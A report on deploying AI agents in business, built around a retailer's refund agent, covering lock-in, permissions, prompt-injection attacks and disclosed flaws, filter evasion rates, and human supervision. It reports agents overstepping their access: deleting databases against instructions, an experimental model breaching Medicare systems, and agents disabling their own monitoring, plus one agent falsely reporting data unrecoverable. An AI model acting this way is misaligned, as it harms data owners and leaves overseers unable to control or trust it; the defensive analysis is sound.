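SAP (2026) stresses that the decision doesn't concern its cloud products. The listed promises also don't cover its API policy or access for agents, so they won't help the retailer's agent record a refund. They may still help a company that uses agents to reduce its staff. If its workforce shrinks by 12%, it can cut its SAP licences by 10%. As the Commission summarises the rule, it can still cut only 10% if its workforce shrinks by 30%.

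In the US, the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in 2024 that included cloud computing and software licensing, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). By February 2026, the FTC had sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the inquiry also covers Microsoft's AI products, including Copilot. The FTC doesn't appear to have filed a complaint or closed the case since.

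A private lawsuit is closer to the retailer's problem. In March 2025 Celonis, which makes software for analysing business processes, sued SAP in California, alleging that SAP used fees and restrictions on extracting customers' data to favour its own competing product. The complaint came before SAP's ban on outside agents, but it raises the same question of whether a company that holds a customer's data may make it expensive or difficult for competitors to use.

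### Losing a model overnight

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Neither Anthropic's customers nor the vendors that built on those models could do anything about the order.

If the retailer's agent had run on one of them with no replacement, about 230 more refund requests a day would have gone to staff. At 12 minutes each, that is 46 hours of work a day, or roughly six extra full-time employees. Over the 19 days, staff would have received about 4,400 additional requests.

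Commercial disputes can have the same effect. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, had to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf at the time. Windsurf said it got less than a week's notice.

An older model from the same developer is the easiest replacement because it is likely to respond similarly to the retailer's instructions. It would have helped in June, when the order covered only two models. A model from a different developer takes more work to prepare, but it also protects the retailer if all of the first developer's models become unavailable.

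A third choice is an open-weight model, which the retailer can download and run on servers it controls, so the developer can't switch it off remotely. But the best of these models are Chinese, and SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, told Reuters that a US customer might rule out components built on Chinese models. He added that open-weight software could serve some back-office tasks regardless of its origin, EconoTimes reported.

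Access to 70 models doesn't protect the retailer if it hasn't tested any of them. It should run its refund test on one replacement in advance, repeat the test whenever it retests the main model, and find out who can make the switch on a weekend. The retailer also depends on the platform itself, because if SAP's service stopped, all 70 models would become unavailable there at once.

### The cost of lock-in

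The retailer can estimate how far its supplier could raise the price before leaving became worthwhile. If the retailer pays $1 per refund request, expects 240,000 requests over the next two years, and would spend $30,000 to move to another platform, the supplier could add up to 12.5 cents to the price of each request. If moving would cost $120,000, the supplier could add up to 50 cents.

The retailer can lower this cost by keeping its own copy of everything a new supplier would need:

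- **Instructions.** The refund policy and the hand-off rules should exist as a dated document outside the vendor's platform. Wording that suits one model may work less well with another, and the platform may add hidden instructions that the retailer never sees.
- **Tool definitions.** For each tool, the retailer needs a description of what it does, the information it takes, its limits and the system behind it. Even for tools that use MCP, the new agent will need its own credentials.
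- **Test cases.** These include the correct answers, the rare and hostile cases and the program that grades the results. They may be the most valuable item on the list, because without them the retailer can't tell whether the new agent is good enough.
- **Logs.** The retailer should export them regularly in a format that other software can read. It will need them to answer complaints about old refunds. Some developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the logs may show what the agent did without fully showing why.
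- **Agent memory.** This is what the agent stores from one case to use in later ones, such as a note that a customer's last parcel went missing. Plain text moves easily. Many systems also store memory as lists of numbers for searching, and a different model can't normally use these, so the retailer has to keep the original text.

The retailer should ask for a sample export before it signs, because owning its data under the contract isn't enough if the platform exports it as 10,000 separate PDF files.

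The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers some rights when they switch providers. Since September 2025, a provider can't require more than two months' notice to start a switch, and it normally has 30 days to complete it. The provider must hand over the data generated by the customer's use, except for its own trade secrets. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for the switch, though it may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed contract early. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules for custom-made services, so a buyer with a heavily customised agent should check which version applies to its contract.

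Customers elsewhere have to negotiate similar terms. The most useful are a right to keep using the service at the old price for perhaps 90 days after the contract ends, and a deadline for the vendor to delete its copies of the data.

### A trial switch for the refund agent

The retailer can reliably learn what leaving would cost only by trying it on a small scale. It picks a second platform that runs a different developer's model and gives two engineers three weeks to get the refund agent working there without the current vendor's help. At $1,000 per engineer per working day, the trial costs $30,000 plus the second platform's fees.

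1. The engineers export the instructions, tool definitions, logs and memory from the current platform. They write down everything that is missing or unreadable.
2. They connect the new agent to a copy of the order, payment and accounting systems. If SAP or another vendor has to approve the new agent, they record how long that takes.
3. They run the refund test on both agents and read every case where the results differ.
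4. If the new agent meets the retailer's thresholds, it handles 5% of live requests for the next two weeks, or about 17 a day. The retailer assigns requests by order number, so that a customer who writes twice reaches the same agent both times.
5. The retailer returns all requests to the old agent and withdraws the new one's credentials. It then checks that no case got lost along the way.

The fourth step needs a safeguard, because two agents might each pay the same claim. Each agent should send the payment software a reference built from the order and the item, and the software should reject any request whose reference matches a payment it has already made.

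The two weeks of live traffic are meant to reveal practical problems, such as a missing permission or a hand-off that reaches nobody. They give only about 230 cases, which is too few to prove that the new agent is safe. Even with no serious errors among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%.

In the engineers' first attempt, the new agent might decide only 91% of cases correctly, compared with 95% for the old one, because half of the old agent's rules were in a vendor template that the retailer couldn't export. The retailer would then know that it can't leave yet and which rules it has to write down first.

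A shop with 1,000 requests a month couldn't justify spending $30,000 on this. If its platform allows, it could instead change just the model and run 100 test cases in an afternoon. It could also have staff handle every refund by hand for a morning, to practise working without the agent.

The best time for the larger retailer to run the trial is a few months before the deadline for cancelling its contract. A vendor that knows the retailer has a working alternative has more reason to offer a good price. If the retailer runs the trial after the contract renews, it may have to wait years to use what it learned.

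## Limiting what an agent can do

During the trial switch, the payment software refuses a second refund for the same boots, whichever agent requests it. That limit holds even if both models are wrong. The retailer needs more limits like it, because some of the people who write to its agent will be trying to trick it. (The retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

### Whose account the agent uses

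An agent signs in to the order system through an account, which determines what it can reach and what the log will show afterwards.

An agent can act with the rights of the employee who gave it the task. If an employee asks for a customer's order history, the order system shows the agent only the records that the employee is allowed to see. But the agent also gets every other right the employee has. If a finance manager asks for a summary of one complaint, the agent can also approve payments, and the log may record its actions as the manager's. This arrangement doesn't suit the refund agent, because no employee starts it.

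The retailer can instead give the agent its own account, with only the rights that refunds require. The log then separates the agent's actions from those of staff, and the retailer can disable the account without locking anyone else out. But people could use the agent to see records they can't open themselves. A warehouse worker might ask it for a customer's home address, so the platform has to check the rights of whoever is asking as well as the agent's own.

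A shared service account is a login that several programs use. Buyers are tempted to reuse one for an agent because it often exists already. Suppose a stock-checking script, a nightly sales export and the refund agent all sign in as "integration". The account needs the rights of all three, so the refund agent can export the entire customer list. If something copies 400 customer records at 2 a.m., the log shows only the name "integration", not which program copied them. Disabling the account would stop all three programs.

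The best choice for most companies is to give each agent its own account and record on every request which person or case the agent is serving. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access, has an extension that can record both the user and the program acting for them. For each case, the platform could issue the refund agent a credential that opens only that customer's orders. If the agent can open two orders at a time instead of 500,000, it can leak far less.

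The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. In it, NIST proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and asks how companies can tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The paper doesn't set requirements.

### Instructions hidden in a refund request

The refund agent's model receives the refund policy, the customer's email and the search results as one body of text. It normally follows the policy and treats the email as material to assess, but nothing guarantees that it will distinguish between them. A prompt injection exploits this weakness. For example, an email about split boots might include a line, invisible to a human reader, saying that the shop has approved payment to a different card.

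The text could be in an attachment or a product review, or come through the shopper's own AI agent, and the shopper may not know about it. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes personal agents that read hidden instructions elsewhere and pass them to a business as the customer's request. It also describes agents that claim a manager's approval, mention a deadline and enlarge the request a little at a time, so that each message looks harmless.

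A program can defend an ordinary database well against a similar attack by sending it commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent defence and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, also considers it unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. The retailer should therefore assume that its agent will sometimes follow an outsider's instructions, and limit what can happen when it does.

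### Private data, outside text and the power to act

The most dangerous arrangement, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

Removing any one of these makes theft much harder. An agent that reads customers' emails and order records but can't send anything might write a false summary, but it can't pass the records to an attacker. An agent that reads outside emails and sends replies but can't see private data has nothing worth stealing. If an agent has private data and can send messages but reads only text that trusted staff wrote, an outsider has no obvious way to instruct it.

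The power to change things belongs on the list too, since an attacker may want a payment more than a customer's address. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, adds this power and advises that an agent working without human supervision have no more than two of three properties: it handles untrusted text, it can reach sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders.

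The refund agent has all three, because it has to read the complaint, look up the order and pay the refund. Even the letter it sends to close the case could carry stolen data. The retailer can't remove any of the three without defeating the agent's purpose, but it can limit the agent to one customer's data and a few kinds of refund.

### Disclosed flaws in products on sale

Security researchers have found serious flaws of this kind in products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. The severity scores below use the industry's standard scale, where 9 or above is critical and 10 is the maximum.

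| Flaw and product | Disclosed | Severity | What an attacker could have reached | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | 9.3 | Emails, files and other data that Copilot could read for the user | None, according to Microsoft |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | 9.4 | Customer and sales records | None made public |
| BodySnatcher, ServiceNow AI Platform | January 2026 | 9.3 | Anything the impersonated user could do, including an administrator | None made public |

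An attacker could exploit EchoLeak just by emailing the victim, who didn't have to click on anything. The security firm Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to install anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw is also evidence against relying on filters, because the attack got past the one Microsoft had built to detect prompt injection, as Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak*.

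ForcedLeak was a vulnerability affecting companies that used Salesforce's Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions from a website form into sales records. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that an outsider could hide instructions in the form, and an agent might follow them when it later read the record. Salesforce told Salesforce Ben, a news site about its products, that it had released patches to stop agents sending output to untrusted web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce also secured an expired web domain that attackers could have exploited. Lists of trusted addresses need to be kept up to date because the domains on them can expire.

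The ServiceNow flaw let an attacker who knew an employee's email address impersonate that person and make agents act with the person's rights, without any prompt injection (Knowles (2026), *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*). Careful permissions for each user are little help when the system mistakes an outsider for the user. The security firm AppOmni found the flaw in October 2025, and ServiceNow deployed its fix on 30 October (PointGuard AI's *ServiceNow “BodySnatcher” AI Platform Vulnerability (CVE-2025-12420)*). The fix covered most systems ServiceNow hosts, but customers who run the software themselves had to install an update (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026)).

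In December 2025 Noma Security, which had found ForcedLeak, disclosed a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, and Google changed how the product retrieves documents.

The firms that found these flaws sell security products, so they benefit from alarming names and wide publicity. But the vendors accepted the findings and changed their software, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. The scores measure how much harm an attack could do, not how likely one is. For the retailer, the most worrying detail is probably that Microsoft took four months to fix EchoLeak, and customers didn't know they were exposed during that time. Until a flaw like this is fixed, the retailer has to rely on its own limits on what an agent can do.

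### The hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied involvement. The hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools in the attack, but people disagree about how much that mattered.

The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports what Binance found about the attack. In June an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the software that stores and moves cryptocurrency, downloaded a program that had been tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September another engineer downloaded malicious code after a fake job interview. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to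 take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft.

The employee in June was trying to install an AI coding tool when a malicious advertisement led them to a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. Somebody looking for any other developer tool could have clicked on the same advertisement. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, therefore goes beyond the evidence in blaming the trend of having AI write software because the employee wanted an AI coding tool.

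Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, gave a more convincing account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal thought the only new element was the hackers' use of the victim's AI. The rest, he said, relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and "none of it required a model".

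Others emphasise the attackers' use of AI. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI was making hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Blaming AI reflects less badly on Binance than blaming an overly broad permission. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) expects AI to "turbocharge" such crimes. Both articles appeared the day before Binance published its findings. They may be right about the general trend, but they don't establish what AI did in this theft.

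*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques. This could mean they injected text into the tool, altered it or simply used it with an engineer's login. If the tool could reach more than the engineer could, its permissions were a large part of the problem. Otherwise, it may just have saved the hackers time.

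The retailer can learn more from the last stage of the theft than from the argument about AI. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reports no evidence that the wallets' secret keys leaked. The hackers submitted withdrawals through the exchange's own systems. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer, points out in a column on the case, *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, that a valid login doesn't make a task legitimate. During the attack, Binance had to devise procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations, and unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours, so the retailer should practise cutting off its agent before it needs to.

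### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an account only the rights its work requires. NIST's general catalogue of security controls has long included this principle, and in 2025 NIST began drafting versions of those controls for AI agents. OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agents, published in December 2025, adds "least agency", which means giving an agent no more independence than it needs.

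Lee recommends separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. The refund agent needs to see an item, its price and its delivery date, but not the customer's date of birth or full card number. It also shouldn't have a general tool for querying the database when a "find order" tool would do.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of the benefit. It tested agents on tasks such as managing email and bank payments, with injected text meant to divert them. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more than half the time, but this fell to 7.5% when the model had to choose the tools it needed before reading any outside text. GPT-4o is now old, but the defense still has a weakness. In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the legitimate task were enough to carry out the attack. The refund agent has this problem, since it has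 to be able to pay refunds and an attacker wants a refund.

### Spending limits outside the model

The payment software enforces the $200 limit, so an injected sentence can't override it. More generally, OWASP recommends that connected systems check whether each request is allowed instead of leaving that decision to the model.

The retailer also needs a daily limit on total refunds, because with only a per-refund limit, an attacker could request 1,000 refunds of $99 and take $99,000. If the agent normally pays about 230 refunds a day at an average of $60, it spends about $14,000, so a $20,000 limit would leave room for a busy day. The software has to count payments still in progress. Otherwise, several requests arriving together could each pass the check and jointly exceed the limit.

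Limiting where the money goes may matter more than limiting the amount. If the software refunds only the original card, and never more than the customer paid for the item, an outsider can't use an email with injected instructions to collect money for somebody else's order. A dishonest shopper could still get her own $80 back with a false photograph. Spending limits also can't stop the agent from revealing an address.

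### Separating reading from acting

The retailer can have a model with no access to tools read the email and fill in a short form with the order number, complaint type and requested refund. Code checks the form against the order system, and another model or a fixed workflow then decides what to do without seeing the original email. The form has no field for an injected instruction, such as one to email the customer list.

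Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich tested a more elaborate design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model plans the steps from the user's trusted request, and another reads outside text but cannot act. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

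That loss is small and the guarantee is strong, but the guarantee covers only the rules somebody has written. If a customer lies about boots being faulty, the form will record the false claim. A free-text field such as "other details" can also carry injected instructions to the next model. This design suits the refund agent better than most agents because most refund requests fit on a short form.

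### Filters and Salesforce's A2X Guard

A filter is a separate program, usually an AI model, that checks incoming text for anything suspicious before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's output before it is sent. Filters are easy to add and stop many crude attacks, but published results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to get past them.

In January 2025 a US government AI safety team at NIST reported that the strongest existing attack on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that testers developed succeeded 81% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found the same problem with 12 published defences, including filters. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

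Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, but 63% of the time within 100 attempts. Newer models may resist better, but the retailer should still ask a vendor for the success rate over many attempts, since an attacker can send as many emails as she likes.

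Salesforce published results for its own filter, A2X Guard, on 3 December 2026. The filter sits between a company's systems and the outside agents that contact them. It checks each message for 17 kinds of risk, taking into account the earlier conversation and the company's written policies. Depending on the company's settings, it lets the message through, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

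Joseph and colleagues tested A2X Guard on 391 conversations containing 5,212 messages and 1,608 policy violations. It caught 75% of the violations and raised false alarms on about 2.3% of harmless messages. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Luna caught 79% but raised false alarms on about a third of harmless messages. A2X Guard was also at least ten times faster.

The low false-alarm rate is an advantage because staff soon start ignoring a filter that stops every third message. But A2X Guard missed about 400 violations. If it had an independent 25% chance of missing each attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 94% chance of getting through at least once. The company could lower that chance by blocking a sender after the first alarm.

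If the retailer's customers all used agents and sent 40,000 messages a month, the filter would wrongly flag 2.3% of them, or about 920. If 40 of the messages were real violations, the filter would catch about 30, so only about one alarm in 32 would be genuine. Violations were far more common in Salesforce's test than they are likely to be in a shop's ordinary traffic.

The published figures also aren't fully consistent. Salesforce gives A2X Guard a score of 73.5 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the filter caught 75% of violations, that score implies about 28% of its alarms were wrong. The false-alarm rate, applied to the same messages, implies about 6%. Salesforce may have counted whole messages for one figure and individual risk checks for the other. It reports 18,389 false alarms for a competing filter on those 5,212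 messages, so it must have counted some messages more than once.

The results are promising, but Salesforce built both the product and the test. The retailer should ask for an independent test in which the attackers know how the filter works and can adapt to it.

### Short-lived credentials

An agent proves its identity with a credential, often a long string of characters called a token. Anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires or the company revokes it. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens that Drift, an AI chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft, used to connect to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers exported data for about ten days and didn't need to trick the agent with injected text.

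If each token had expired after ten minutes, a stolen copy would soon have been useless. Limits of several hours may be too long. Lee cites a case Google published in September 2026, in which an intruder used AI to plan, build and run a large credential theft in under six hours.

Short token expiry doesn't help if the attacker controls the system that requests new tokens. It also doesn't stop an agent that follows an injected instruction while its token is valid, and ten minutes is enough time to pay a wrong refund.

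### Permissions for the refund agent

For the agent's first months, a limit of $100 for unattended refunds would be safer than the policy's $200. If 1,000 refunds a month fall between $100 and $200, and an employee spends two minutes approving each, the lower limit costs about 33 hours of work a month. (Approval helps only if employees actually check the cases, which the next section examines.)

| Action | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit |
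|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Open only the orders of the customer in the current case | A credential issued for that case |
| Refund up to $100 | Pay alone, once per item, to the original card | Payment software |
| Refund above $100 and up to $200 | Prepare the payment, which an employee must approve | Payment software |
| Refund above $200 | Pass the case to staff with the evidence | Payment software rejects the agent's request |
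| All refunds in one day | Pay up to $20,000, then stop until an employee has looked into it | Payment software |
| Change card or bank details | Nothing | The agent has no tool or right to do it |
| Write to the customer | Send to the address on the order, with links only to the shop's own site | Email system |
| Update the accounts | Add an entry that matches a confirmed payment, without editing or deleting others | Accounting software |
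| Change its own instructions, permissions or log | Nothing | A separate administrator account |

The retailer can test most of these limits without the model. An engineer signs in with the agent's credential and sends forbidden requests directly to each system, such as a refund of $100.01 without approval, a payment to a new card, or a search for another customer's order. If any request succeeds, the retailer has to fix that system's permissions, because the system would still accept the request even with a better model or filter.

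## Supervising agents in operation

The payment software would stop the refund agent from paying a new card, but it wouldn't stop an $80 refund for the wrong pair of boots. The amount is under $100, the money goes back to the original card and the accounts match the payment. To find that mistake, the retailer needs somebody to read the case or a program that notices something odd about it. (The retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

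### Approval, review, sampling and alerts

When an action requires approval, the agent prepares it and waits for an employee to agree. The employee can then prevent a mistake rather than discover it afterward, so approval suits actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as making a large payment or closing an account. But approval delays the action when no employee is available, so a shopper who requests a refund on Saturday evening may have to wait until Monday for her money.

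With review afterwards, the agent acts at once and an employee reads the finished cases, perhaps the next morning. This works for mistakes the retailer can still correct, like a wrong accounting entry or a wrongly refused payment, but not for a letter that has already revealed a customer's address.

Sampling means reviewing only some of the cases. It shows roughly how often the agent makes mistakes and whether that rate is changing, but reviewers do not see most individual mistakes. That is acceptable for frequent, cheap mistakes, such as refunds that are a few dollars too high.

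An automatic alert comes from a program that checks every action against a rule. The agent normally settles about ten cases an hour, so a rule could pause it and call an employee if it settled 40. Alerts are quick and cheap, and they suit faults that build up fast. But they catch only patterns that somebody anticipated, so a single refund for the wrong boots would look ordinary and trigger no alert.

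Customers also report the agent's mistakes, but mostly the ones that hurt them. A shopper will probably complain if the agent refuses a valid claim, but probably not if it pays $80 too much. The retailer should therefore give every refused customer an easy way to reach a person, and focus more of its own checks on payments.

### Checking 10,000 actions

The agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, each to pay, refuse or hand off. Checking every decision at two minutes each would take 333 hours a month, the work of about two full-time employees. Checking a random 5% sample would take 17 hours.

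If 20 of the month's actions are seriously wrong, a 5% sample will contain one of them on average, and it will miss all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the retailer would have to check about 14% of the actions, which would take 46 hours.

It can do much better in the same 17 hours by checking a larger share of the risky actions. Suppose it marks 1,000 actions as risky, for example because the search returned more than one order or the customer has already had several refunds, and that 14 of the 20 faulty actions are among them. If staff check 300 of the risky actions and 200 of the other 9,000, they will find about four faulty actions on average and miss all 20 less than 1% of the time.

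This depends on the retailer guessing correctly where the risk is. If all 20 faulty actions were among the 9,000 ordinary ones, staff would have a 64% chance of missing all of them, which is worse than with a plain random sample. The 200 checks of ordinary actions are worth keeping because they can show that the rules for marking cases are wrong.

A risk-based sample also exaggerates the overall error rate. Four faulty actions in 500 would give a rate of 0.8%, when the true rate is 0.2%. The retailer has to calculate the rate for each group and then average the rates, weighting each by its group's share of all actions.

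### How well people catch AI errors

These calculations assume that an employee who looks at a faulty action will notice the fault. Experiments in other fields suggest that people often don't, especially when a computer has already proposed an answer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

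People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An employee checking a good agent is in much the same position as the volunteers when tools were rare. If the retailer's staff also missed 30% of the faulty actions they checked, the chance that a 5% random sample would reveal none of the 20 would rise from 36% to 49%.

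People may review an agent's work less carefully when the agent is better. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one.

Employees understandably come to approve an agent's actions as a matter of routine. If the agent is right 98% of the time, an employee who clicks "approve" without reading will be right 49 times out of 50. Clicking also takes two seconds, while reading takes two minutes, which matters when the queue keeps growing.

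In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic saw a related change among users of its coding agent. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, which may be sensible for work they can easily undo.

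The design of the approval screen can help employees catch an agent's mistakes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the software made them think first, for instance by asking them to decide before they saw the suggestion. The participants liked those designs least. For refunds, the screen could show the email and the order, ask the employee for an amount, and only then show the agent's proposal.

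None of these experiments involved refund agents, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The retailer can test its own staff by adding 20 deliberately wrong proposals a month to the approval queue, after making sure the payment software will reject them whatever the employee clicks. If staff catch 12, they are probably missing a good share of the real mistakes too. Airports test screeners similarly by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage.

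### Loosening supervision in stages

The agent settles 7,000 of the 10,000 requests and hands the rest to staff to decide. The retailer could reduce its checking of the 7,000 in three stages.

| Stage | What staff check | Hours a month | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve every payment and refusal | 233 | A month with no serious errors among the proposals, and staff catch most of the planted ones |
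| 2 | Approve the 1,000 refunds between $100 and $200, and review a random 3,000 of the other 6,000 decisions the next morning | 133 | No serious errors in the 3,000 |
| 3 | Approve the same 1,000 refunds, and check 500 other decisions chosen by risk | 50 | None |

As in the tests before launch, 3,000 clean cases at stage 2 would mean the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.1%. Time alone is a poor condition, because three months without a reported error show very little if nobody read the cases.

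Supervision should tighten much faster than it loosens. After a single serious error, staff should go back to approving every case of that kind the same day. They should also return to full approval when there is a new model, new instructions or a new product line, until the retailer has retested the agent. If complaints rise or staff correct a larger share of cases, reviewing a larger sample may be enough.

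A sudden fall in corrections also deserves attention, because staff may have stopped reading the agent's output. It's just as possible that the agent has improved, and checking whether staff still catch the planted errors will show which explanation is right.

### Deletions by coding agents

Agents have destroyed data at several companies without anyone having attacked them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. He learned of the deletion by questioning the agent, which also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not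 act.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted three months of customer data at the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes the argument that followed. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed several suppliers, including the coding tool Cursor and the model, Claude Opus, while many people online blamed Crane. The agent had found an access token that allowed it to delete storage, and the backups were in the same place as the data. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately. Both sides have a point, since the agent shouldn't have used the token and nobody should have left it where the agent could find it.

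Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations. A program that empties a junction without checking where it points can delete the files stored there.

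The following month, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an even more expensive failure, if the story is accurate. An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season and months of work, and the backup failed too.

Closer monitoring would have helped little in the faster cases, because a person can't react to 470 deletions a second. The agents needed narrower permissions, and their owners needed backups that the agents couldn't reach and that someone had recently tested by restoring them.

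### The Medicare breach

An agent can also harm an organisation that never bought it. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia.

The model had trouble finding the figure. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model found a way into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote some files of its own, "all still with the objective of trying to find the information". OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

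Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the breach to 19 June, though nobody noticed it at the time. In July, another incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, prompted OpenAI to search billions of earlier runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the breach. OpenAI told the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. In that email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later said the model had retrieved some.

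OpenAI has since added network restrictions and more monitoring. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told parliament that the company now reports such incidents immediately and has an "immediate intervention" system for agents capable of unauthorised actions (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The Australian government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

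The case is weak evidence about agents on sale, because OpenAI never meant to release this model, but it is better evidence about monitoring. OpenAI had records of what the model did, but found the breach in them only when another incident gave it a reason to look. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI also took months to discover or disclose two further incidents that it rated "critical".

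In October 2026 OpenAI also reported that some agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Treating models as insiders

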